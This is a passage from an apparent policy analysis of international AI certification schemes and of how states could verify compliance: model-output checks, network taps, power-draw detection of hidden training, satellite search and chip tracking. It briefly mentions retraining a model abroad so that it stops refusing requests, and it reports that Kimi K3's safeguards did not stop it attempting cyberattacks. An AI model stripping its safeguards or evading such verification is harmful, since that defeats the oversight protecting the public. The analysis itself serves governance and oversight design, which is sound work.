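| Basic aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Continuing inspections | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

In West and Central Africa, the 2024 average was 83% for basic law but only 36% for resolving safety problems. A country could similarly have an excellent AI law but a regulator that couldn't stop a dangerous release. The IAIO would therefore need a separate pass mark for enforcement, since a good overall average could hide a failure there.

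Oversight can also deteriorate between audits. When ICAO audited countries again, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. But audits are infrequent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audit activities in 2025, with seven postponements. At that rate it would take almost ten years to reach every member once. ICAO identified 2,862 deficiencies that year and closed 985. The programme's head sees a need to consider time limits for old results.

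Flying has become much safer over the same decades, but ICAO attributes part of the improvement to better technology. Its figures cannot show how much came from the audits rather than from everything else that airlines and governments did.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits governments' oversight of shipping. IMO (2026) announced that it had finished its first compulsory round of audits, which began in 2016 and covered 168 countries, or 94% of its members. Members face an audit every nine years, according to Shipping Australia (2026). That gap is far too long for AI, since OpenAI released its first GPT model less than nine years before the end of 2026.

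The IMO is also more secretive than ICAO. Each member state can designate an authorised person to access audit documents, and the summaries of lessons learned are anonymous, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*. These lessons also take years to emerge. IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)* covers 82 audits from 2016 to 2022, but the organisation's committees did not finish endorsing the results until April 2025. An AI regulator could not wait that long to learn that regulators elsewhere had missed the same kind of attack.

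Shipping has a second check that AI would lack. If a country oversees its ships badly, officials in foreign ports can board them, detain them or refuse them entry. To get the same protection for AI, Japan would have to retest a model that Canada had already tested, and certifying countries should avoid that duplication. As a compromise, Japan could repeat a small sample of Canada's tests.

Shipowners can also register vessels in countries they have little other connection to, sometimes because the rules are lenient. AI companies might likewise move to a country with lenient rules. Trager and colleagues would partly prevent this by considering where a company trained its model as well as where it is headquartered. The rule would also have to cover later training, or a company could do most of the training in Canada and then train the model elsewhere to stop refusing requests.

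### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) provides the best evidence on whether economic pressure changes what governments do. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. It now also targets the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction, through a network of more than 200 jurisdictions and observers, according to FATF (2026).

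The FATF's "grey list" names countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them. Its "black list" names those that have not done enough and are not cooperating. *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that on 30 October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list, while Iran, North Korea and Burma stayed on the black list. Vietnam remained on the grey list after moving slowly on reform, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

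Grey-listing works without forbidding any transaction. Foreign banks become more cautious about a listed country, or stop dealing with its banks to save the cost of extra checks. Economists disagree about the size of the effect. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) put the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP.

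For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the newer estimate means a loss of $325–650 million in a quarter. The older one, also based on quarterly figures, would mean $1.9 billion. The estimates may differ partly because the newer study was designed to separate the effect of the listing itself from changes that banks had already made during the FATF's long evaluation. Some earlier studies found almost no effect, including one of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 that is cited in both papers.

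Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40–70% of the lost inflows after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. If the IAIO wrongly withdrew Canada's certificate, Canadian companies might not get all their customers back after it corrected the mistake. The IAIO would therefore need to give countries a warning, time to respond and an independent appeal.

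Governments seem to respond to this pressure. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Lagarda and Verastegui did not measure whether criminals launder less money as a result, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this is inherently hard to assess. An AI scheme could have the same problem if its administrators counted new regulators and laws but could not determine whether fewer people had acquired dangerous capabilities.

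This kind of pressure also affects some countries more than others. Inflows fell mainly in emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. The United States and China, which matter most for frontier AI, have much more power to resist or retaliate. North Korea has so few legal ties to foreign banks that another restriction changes little. An AI list would probably have the most influence over places such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which host large data centres and depend on foreign trade and chips. That would still be useful, since a developer looking for lenient rules might otherwise choose one of them.

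### Could a customs officer find the AI in a product?

The IAIO's import ban would require officials to know which AI model contributed to a product. This is much harder than knowing which country a payment comes from, as banks do.

If Canada has lost its certificate and a Brazilian factory uses the Canadian AI model to design a washing machine, Japan ought to refuse the machine. But the machine contains no Canadian software, and a customs officer could take it apart without learning that the model was used to design it.

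A product that contains a model would be easier to check. An inspector could compute a digital fingerprint of the model file in a household robot and look it up in a register of certified models. But even slight further training would change the fingerprint, so the register would need an entry for every altered version.

Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where certified and uncertified wood look the same. The Forest Stewardship Council therefore requires a certificate from each company that handles the wood on its way to market. AI would need a similar chain of declarations, and a longer chain is more likely to contain an error. If a car had 200 suppliers and each supplier's declaration about its use of AI had an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 200 were correct would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

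The United States is planning a system for tracing physical goods. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and minerals. The State Department has offered funding for a platform that would record where shipments of these goods come from, beginning with a trial at Panama's ports. The platform could help enforce a ban on exporting chips to uncertified countries, but it would not show which AI model a chip's buyer later used to design a product such as a washing machine.

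A narrower import ban would be more practical. It could cover models, online AI services and products that contain a model, but not goods that a model only helped to design. Certified countries would lose some of their leverage over uncertified ones, but the ban would limit proliferation almost as well, because buying goods that a dangerous model helped to design doesn't give the buyer access to the model.

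### Accepting one another's certificates

Under mutual recognition, Japan and Germany agree to accept Canadian certificates and Canada agrees to accept theirs, with no international body judging Canada. If Canada certifies a model and Brazil is outside the agreement, Brazil assesses the model again, so two authorities assess it instead of four.

The closest precedent is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which has about 30 member countries, not including China or Russia. Somewhat more than half issue certificates, and the others only accept them. Before a country can issue certificates, experts from other members watch its certification body at work, and members continue to check one another afterwards.

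Under the arrangement's 2014 text, members have to recognise an ordinary certificate only up to EAL2, the second-lowest assurance level. Under the previous version, they recognised every certificate up to EAL4. They still recognise some checks from levels up to EAL4 if the certificate follows requirements that members have developed together for that type of product. A member may also refuse a certificate for a product it needs to protect classified information.

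At higher levels such as EAL4, evaluators examine a product's source code and search harder for weaknesses, so the outcome depends more on their skill. Another government cannot easily confirm that they did the work well. Governments may also be unwilling to share their best methods of attack, which their partners would need to test a product equally hard. A group of European countries that trusted one another more did recognise higher levels for smart cards and similar devices.

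AI certificates would run into the same limits sooner. Japan could accept Canada's results from testing a model on an agreed set of questions about toxins, because Japanese officials could repeat some of the questions in a day. It would find it much harder to rely on a Canadian finding that a developer's data centre could withstand a foreign intelligence service. The evidence might include classified attack methods, and the developer would not want a description of its defences sent abroad. The parts of a certificate that matter most for frontier models are therefore the hardest for other countries to recognise. Under a realistic agreement, many countries might recognise each other's ordinary safeguard tests, while a much smaller group, perhaps countries that already share intelligence, would also recognise each other's security findings.

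Recognition would also spread mistakes. If Canada wrongly passed the model, Japan and Germany would admit it too. Developers might also apply to one country after another until one approved their model. Suppose ten countries recognise one another's certificates and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. A developer who could apply to all ten would have a 40% chance of getting a certificate valid everywhere. To prevent this, members could require developers to apply in their home country, or treat one country's refusal as binding on all until the developer had fixed the fault.

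### Shared tests and the Appia Foundation

Countries can recognise one another's results only if their assessors do comparable work. A test in which the Canadian model can search the internet and run programs may reveal abilities that a plain conversation does not. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessor should disclose, including the exact system, its tools, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. With that information, Japanese officials could at least judge whether the Canadian test resembled their own.

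OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the non-profit Linux Foundation, to make such comparisons easier. Appia will turn international standards into detailed criteria that outside assessors can apply to models, computing infrastructure and finished applications. The criteria are meant to help national institutions trust one another's work. They would be useful because broad standards leave assessors to invent their own tests. But OpenAI would itself be assessed against these criteria, so governments should make sure independent experts also help write them. Appia's specifications would also be voluntary unless a government or customer required them.

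National AI institutes have begun to cooperate in ways that certification between countries would require. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network in 2024 and have run joint tests to compare their methods. The British and American institutes also assessed Kimi K3 together. The network cannot issue certificates or block a release, and its members differ greatly in staff and access to models. But it could supply experts to observe a new country's assessors at work, as Common Criteria members do.

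### A forum that offers access to frontier models

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a central international forum for AI in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, as summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives, independent experts and others would agree on standards and analyse what models can do. As an incentive, countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology. Altman wants the United States to lead the forum but also argues that no single country should dominate AI.

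The idea had come up two weeks earlier, when the heads of several AI companies had lunch with the G7 leaders in France. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane said afterwards that the countries and companies were moving towards agreement on a forum for "the different democratic countries". He hoped common standards would help those countries keep access to frontier models. At the summit, Hassabis also called for an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

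The people behind the idea compare it to institutions with very different powers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, mentioned the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which he once chaired. Its members agree on financial rules and review one another's progress, but the board has no legal power to impose them. Altman mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is backed by a treaty and sends inspectors to nuclear plants.

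A body like the Financial Stability Board could start quickly, because governments would not have to ratify a treaty. National regulators would have to put its decisions into effect, and the United States does not yet have a law that would let a regulator do so. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the companies' proposal self-serving but worth accepting if governments can enforce the results and civil society helps write the standards. It notes that FATF standards were not voluntary in practice, because a country that ignored them could end up on the black list.

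Under Altman's plan, the forum's experts might assess the Canadian model once, and Canada, Japan and Germany would rely on the result. If Brazil refused to join, the company might have to withhold the model from Brazilian customers. That would be a serious loss for a bank or laboratory that wanted the best system available.

But the penalty would not last long, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Brazil could wait, or run a slightly weaker Chinese model on its own computers, where no foreign government could switch it off. Joining the forum would be worthwhile only as long as its members kept producing models that were clearly better than the free ones.

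Washington also weakened the offer five days before the G7 lunch, when the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A country that accepted the forum's rules in return for access would want assurance that an American official could not end that access overnight. A written promise of notice and a right of appeal would help, although the United States would probably insist on an exception for emergencies.

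Offering access as a reward also conflicts with the purpose of the scheme if it spreads dangerous capabilities. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the nuclear agency to learn technological secrets. The forum could reduce this risk by letting members use models only on the developers' own computers, where safeguards and account checks still apply, and never sharing the weights.

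| | Certifying countries | Mutual recognition | US-led forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the Canadian model | Canada's regulator | Canada's assessors | Undecided, perhaps the forum's experts |
| Why Japan and Germany admit it | The IAIO has certified Canada | They have agreed to accept Canadian certificates | It meets the forum's standard |
| What happens if Brazil stays out | Members ban its AI products and may refuse it chips | It assesses the model again | It may lose access to the model |
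| Main weakness | Officials cannot trace AI in most goods | Countries keep their most important evidence secret | Open-weight models reduce the value of access |

Trager and colleagues think a small club of countries could begin sooner than a global organisation and that its members would share sensitive information more readily. The club would have less authority over countries outside it. Trager and colleagues suggest the two could coexist, with a minimum standard for the world and stricter rules among close allies.

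### The Paris Call and the United Nations

The agreements governments have reached are much weaker. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing warnings could be useful before any certificate exists, because a way round one model's safeguards may also work on others.

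The United Nations, by contrast, has 193 member states but has agreed on little. All of them could take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

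A year is ambitious but may be feasible. In 1944, 52 governments took little more than a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. But their interests were closer than those of today's leading AI powers, and ICAO did not start its audit programme until 1999. Governments might agree on the outline of an AI organisation by the end of 2027 and still need years to build one that could audit a country's regulator.

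### Objections from countries left out

Many governments fear that safety rules would preserve the lead of the countries that already have the technology. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. When the UN asked governments, companies, researchers and others for their priorities before the Geneva meeting, only governments put building up countries' own capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. A finance minister in a poor country may reasonably ask why the country should pay for an AI regulator when it has no AI company to regulate.

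Trager and colleagues answer that the IAIO could monitor companies for such countries, train their officials and help share the benefits of safe AI. They give the example of Kyrgyzstan, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped correct problems that ICAO had identified in a 2016 audit. They would also reserve places on the IAIO's board for countries without frontier developers.

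This deals with the cost better than with the imbalance of power, because countries with frontier developers would still know the most about the technology and have the most influence over the standards. A less demanding certificate might make the bargain fairer. A country with no frontier developer and no large data centre could qualify by showing that it would notice if either appeared and that it had the legal power to act. It should not have to copy Canada's whole system.

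### China's objection

A forum for democracies would exclude China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes unilateral coercive measures and "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. China is also building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish it, and that its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

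Supporters of a democratic forum can rightly reply that its members would share sensitive information with one another that they would never share with Beijing. That is a reason to keep some information inside a small group, but not to leave China out of every agreement. If each bloc certified only its own models, a developer refused certification by one bloc could sell in the other. If Chinese companies kept publishing weights, people in the forum's countries could also download them.

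Jurisdictional certification could accommodate China more easily, because the IAIO would assess what a country's regulator does, not how the country chooses its government. To qualify, China would have to extend its existing review to cover dangerous capabilities and published weights. The United States and China would still have to trust the IAIO's judgement of each other, and neither would welcome foreign officials scrutinising its leading laboratories. They might begin by promising only to block the publication of any model that failed an agreed biological test.

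### Would the import ban break trade law?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict discrimination between countries and between foreign and domestic products. An exporter could complain that the IAIO's ban blocked a harmless product because of where somebody had trained a model.

In an appendix defending their own plan, Trager and colleagues reply that WTO agreements allow measures that protect life and health or a country's essential security. The agreements also favour technical rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could provide. The test of whether a ban is necessary considers how important its purpose is, how much it contributes to that purpose, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI's dangers to make the purpose important enough, but accept that the ban's contribution and the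 alternatives would depend on its design.

Those two points could defeat a broad ban. Keeping out a washing machine does little to prevent a biological attack, and Japan could take the less restrictive step of testing the AI model that helped design the machine. The plan would be easier to defend if a company in an uncertified country could submit its model directly to an assessor in a certified one. A safe company could then sell abroad even if its government had no competent regulator, and Japan could argue that it was excluding untested models rather than countries it disliked.

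Retaliation may worry governments more than a legal defeat. The WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a country that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved. China exports more than $3 trillion of goods a year, and many of its factories use AI. If Japan banned all goods made using uncertified Chinese models, China could respond with its own bans within days. A ban on selling a few untested frontier models would give China much less reason to retaliate.

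## Checking compliance across borders

Any system of certification between countries depends on one government believing what another says about its developers. Canada and Japan might trust each other enough for this, but the United States and China would not. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, notes that countries may refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see that their rivals are behaving similarly.

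Suppose China certified a new closed model and asked the United States to accept the certificate. American officials would want to know whether four claims were true:

1. The model on sale is the one the assessor examined.
2. The developer guards the weights as the certificate states.
3. Nobody used China's known data centres to train a model that escaped assessment.
4. China has no unknown data centres where someone could have trained one.

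In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide the problem in much the same way, though they mention guarding weights only in passing. They point out that a country planning a violation would choose the kind least likely to be caught. If the checks on three claims each caught 90% of violations and the check on the fourth caught 20%, a well-informed violator would face about a 20% chance of being caught.

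| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The certified model is the one on sale | A trusted copy of the model reproduces the service's answers | Working software, and a pilot on one rack of servers |
| The weights are guarded as stated | Inspectors examine the premises, systems and staff | Company statements and some national rules, but no international inspections |
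| Known sites trained nothing else | Records explain nearly all the computing the sites did | Prototypes, mostly on single chips |
| No unknown sites exist | Records explain where nearly every advanced chip is | Satellite images of large sites, and sales records for most chips |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, taps on the network cables between the chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three could start soon because they need little new technology, but many of the technical tools did not exist in 2025 or had not been seriously tested.

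The other large study of 2025 is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues in the Oxford group. According to IAPS's summary, the study examines several possible agreements and makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. Such assumptions are the right way to test a scheme meant for rivals. A Lawfare article that builds on the study concludes that verification is possible but not trivial.

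### Nuclear accounting and what it missed in Iraq

The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses each of the agency's methods to see which could work for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar agency that would first evaluate frontier models and only later try out audits and inspections of data centres.

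Under a full safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. IAEA inspectors weigh and sample the material, read the operator's books, and use seals and cameras to find out whether anyone moved anything between visits. They then do a simple sum:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180 should end it with 520. If inspectors measure 517, either three kilograms are missing or the scales are slightly wrong, so they compare the gap with the known measurement error.

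This works for material that a country has declared. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had spent years secretly working to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

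In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it give the agency more information and let inspectors visit more places and take samples that may contain traces of undeclared nuclear work. AI inspectors could not use sampling, because training a model leaves no residue to collect. Outside the building, the only evidence would be waste heat, electricity bills and what people say.

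Random inspections of declared sites won't find a violation at an undeclared one. Suppose a country declares 50 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit ten at random. If they always recognise a violation when they visit, their chance of finding it is 10/50, or 20%. If they draw a new random ten every year and the violation continues, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But if the violation is at a 51st site that the country never declared, the chance is zero, even if inspectors visit all 50 declared sites every week.

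Inspectors therefore need outside leads. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

### Is the certified model the one on sale?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily check that it is the certified version by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one on the certificate. Customers of a closed model cannot make this comparison because they see only the model's answers.

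Identical copies of a model can give different answers to the same question, which complicates the obvious check of comparing a deployed model's answers with those of a trusted copy of the certified model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times, with the deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers. This happens because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. These differences can change a word, which can alter the rest of the answer.

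DiFR is a method for telling this harmless variation from a real change. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token a score, and the software adds some random noise and picks the candidate with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

The temperature setting controls how much the noise affects the choice of each token. The noise comes from a random number generator, and anyone who knows the generator's starting number can reproduce the noise exactly. Under DiFR, the company and the checker agree on that number. The checker feeds the question and the company's answer into the trusted copy and measures, for each token, how far the company's choice scores below the copy's choice.

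For example, at temperature 1, the copy might give "river" a score of 4.0 and "lake" 3.7. Adding noise of 0.1 to "river" and 0.6 to "lake" brings the totals to 4.1 and 4.3, so the copy picks "lake". If the company's answer also has "lake", the gap is zero. If it has "river", the gap is 0.2. Rounding occasionally produces a small gap, but a different model produces many gaps, and larger ones.

In the experiments, an honest company and the checker chose the same token more than 98% of the time. Within 300 tokens (a few paragraphs), DiFR could almost perfectly tell a full model from one that had been heavily compressed to save money. A variant needed only two tokens, but the company had to supply compact records of the model's internal calculations. A switch to a different model should be easier to spot than compression. Checking also takes less computation than producing the answers, because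 the checker's copy of the model can process a finished text all at once and the checker needs to test only a sample of them.

Customers can already use DiFR on open-weight models that other companies host. For a closed model, someone must hold a trusted copy of the weights, which developers will resist. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says it is building a pilot that combines DiFR with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is an engineering firm that makes such equipment, which is a reason to discount its optimism somewhat, but a working rack would be a real advance over software alone.

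*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how such a tap would work. The tap sits on every link between the data centre and the outside world and records fingerprints of the traffic. A separate, trusted group of computers can later rerun some of the questions to confirm that the declared model gave the recorded answers. The tap does not directly reveal computing that stays inside the building.

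A chip could also produce a signed report of what it is running, which is called attestation. A security feature makes the chip start only with approved system software, which then signs a record of the model, code and data behind each result. Parts of this exist. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version of such records and a pilot in which AISI used protected hardware to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. But they doubt that the current and next generations of AI chips are secure enough to convince a rival state. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. For now, attestation seems better suited to allies, or to a regulator checking companies at home.

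The strongest guarantee would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced an answer and reveals nothing else about the model. These proofs are far too slow to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds per token for a small model from 2023. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

### Are the weights guarded as stated?

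Somebody has to visit the developer, check who has access and test the defences, because satellites and power meters cannot show whether a developer meets the security rules. Security features in the chips could confirm compliance with some rules, such as a requirement that copies of the weights be readable only on approved chips, but most of the other rules depend on people.

Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers are well suited to revealing whether a developer follows security practices that affect most employees' daily work. If a certificate states that two people must approve every copy of the model weights, the engineers who handle the weights know whether this rule is followed. Far fewer people would know about an unpatched flaw in a firewall.

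A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 300 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95%. If only ten people know, it is under 10%. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that these teams could shrink as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

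A good whistleblower programme would offer anonymity, rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and foreign inspectors. All of this needs the host government's consent. If a country treats talking to foreign officials as treason, a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

No such programme exists between countries, and there are no international inspections of how developers guard their weights. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company yet met SL3, the RAND level meant to stop crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. A foreign government has few ways other than espionage to find out whether that has changed. A foreign certificate for this claim depends more on trust in the issuing country than a certificate for any of the other three claims.

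### What else did the known data centres do?

Checking this claim resembles nuclear accounting, but with hours of chip time instead of kilograms. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator's records attribute 68.4 million of them to idle time, answering customers or approved training, the other 3.6 million, or 5%, are unexplained.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, the unexplained hours allow about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and two such months would be enough to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The accounts at a large site therefore have to balance to within a few per cent, and Baker and colleagues accept that outside measurements may not be that precise. They consider the method best suited to agreements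 that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

Inspectors can check the operator's description of approved training by rerunning a few randomly chosen stretches of it on trusted chips. They start each rerun from one of the developer's saved checkpoints, continue to the next, and see whether they get nearly the same result. This helps to confirm that the declared training took place as described, but it does not establish that the chips did nothing else. Researchers are therefore also trying to tell what a chip is doing from the electricity it draws.

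The best result so far is in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026). Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip, recorded 23.4 hours of current, and built a program to recognize the current when the chip was idle or answering users, the only work the hypothetical operator had declared. Without being given any examples of training, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

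Two other teams reported similar prototypes in 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp also measured current, and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on kinds of model that were new to their program. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip, but they relied on readings from the chips' own instruments, which an inspector would have more reason to doubt.

Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these and look for simultaneous alarms on thousands of chips, which a frontier training run would cause, but nobody has tried this at scale. The experiment is also narrower than the third claim. Its method can establish that a data centre declared for serving customers is not training anything, but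 a developer's main sites do plenty of approved training, and telling that apart from unapproved training is harder.

More realistic trials have begun. According to Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment, and a government-funded team of attackers decides how to test it and publishes the results, including failures. Such evidence would be more convincing than a manufacturer's demonstration.

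### Could a country have unknown sites?

Large data centres are easy to detect. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company statements and a model of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of electricity for its computers. Epoch used public sources, so intelligence agencies can presumably make better estimates.

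Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate satellite photography and heat imaging as highly feasible and available within a year, but warn that photographs are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images, alongside other methods, as an independent check on what companies publish.

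Software that looks for data centres in satellite images can miss small ones. In a test described in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), it recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100 chips, which need cooling equipment that is large and unusual for a building of that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

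At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to do 10²⁵ operations and about 290 days to do 10²⁶. A site with 1,000 would take 290 days to do 10²⁵. Satellites can therefore give reasonable warning of an unknown site able to train a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ within a year, but not of one able to train a model at the European threshold of 10²⁵. As training becomes more efficient, it will also take fewer chips to train an equally dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for unknown sites will be the first part of any agreement to fail.

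They also do not rule out that a country could deliberately conceal a data centre with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Electricity records help a little, if the host country shares them. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too.

The alternative is to track the chips. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Even when the owner is known, the building that houses the chips may not be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then.

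New chips are much easier to track than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Belfield compares this with the equipment that nuclear exporters control, where each item has between six and 59 manufacturers. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, perhaps with the help of location checks, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. This would put them in a better position than the IAEA was in before 1991. Tracking new chips would still not account for the million or so existing chips whose location is unknown today.

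### What outsiders learned about Kimi K3

Testers can establish some facts about a foreign model without inspectors. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American testing bodies issued a joint assessment a week later, before the weights were due to be published. The assessment mentions no help from the Chinese government.

In the test with 41 Chrome browser vulnerabilities, which also gave credit for partial progress towards a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the whole exercise that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once somebody told it to and gave it initial access.

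If a Chinese certificate had stated that Kimi K3 refused to help with hacking, this assessment would have disproved it within days. A government can therefore check the most important part of a foreign certificate itself, as long as foreigners can use the model.

The testers had less evidence than they would have had for an American model. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they could run only some of their tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. They published nothing about biology. Testing Kimi K3 also could not show how well Moonshot had guarded the weights before publication, what else the company had trained, or whether it was keeping a stronger model to itself. Those are the second, third and fourth claims, and checking them requires some kind of access or intelligence.

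### Inspection and secrecy

Governments least want to give inspectors access, because an inspector who can rerun a developer's training has seen its methods, and someone could steal a trusted copy of the weights from an inspector, as from any other assessor.

The same reluctance nearly stopped the first nuclear test ban. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that by early 1963 the remaining disagreement between Washington and Moscow was over how many inspections each could make on the other's territory each year. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets, who suspected that inspectors would be spies, offered three. They never agreed. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders, but left underground tests legal.

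An AI agreement could likewise cover only what outsiders can check, such as the behaviour of models on sale and the existence of very large data centres. Such an agreement would be worth having, but it would not cover theft or secret training.

The main technical remedy is a small group of computers that both sides have reason to trust, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspecting country supplies and guards the machines, so it knows that they run its tests properly. The inspected country controls the room around them and everything that leaves the room. The developer loads the model, the machines run the tests, and only the results come out.

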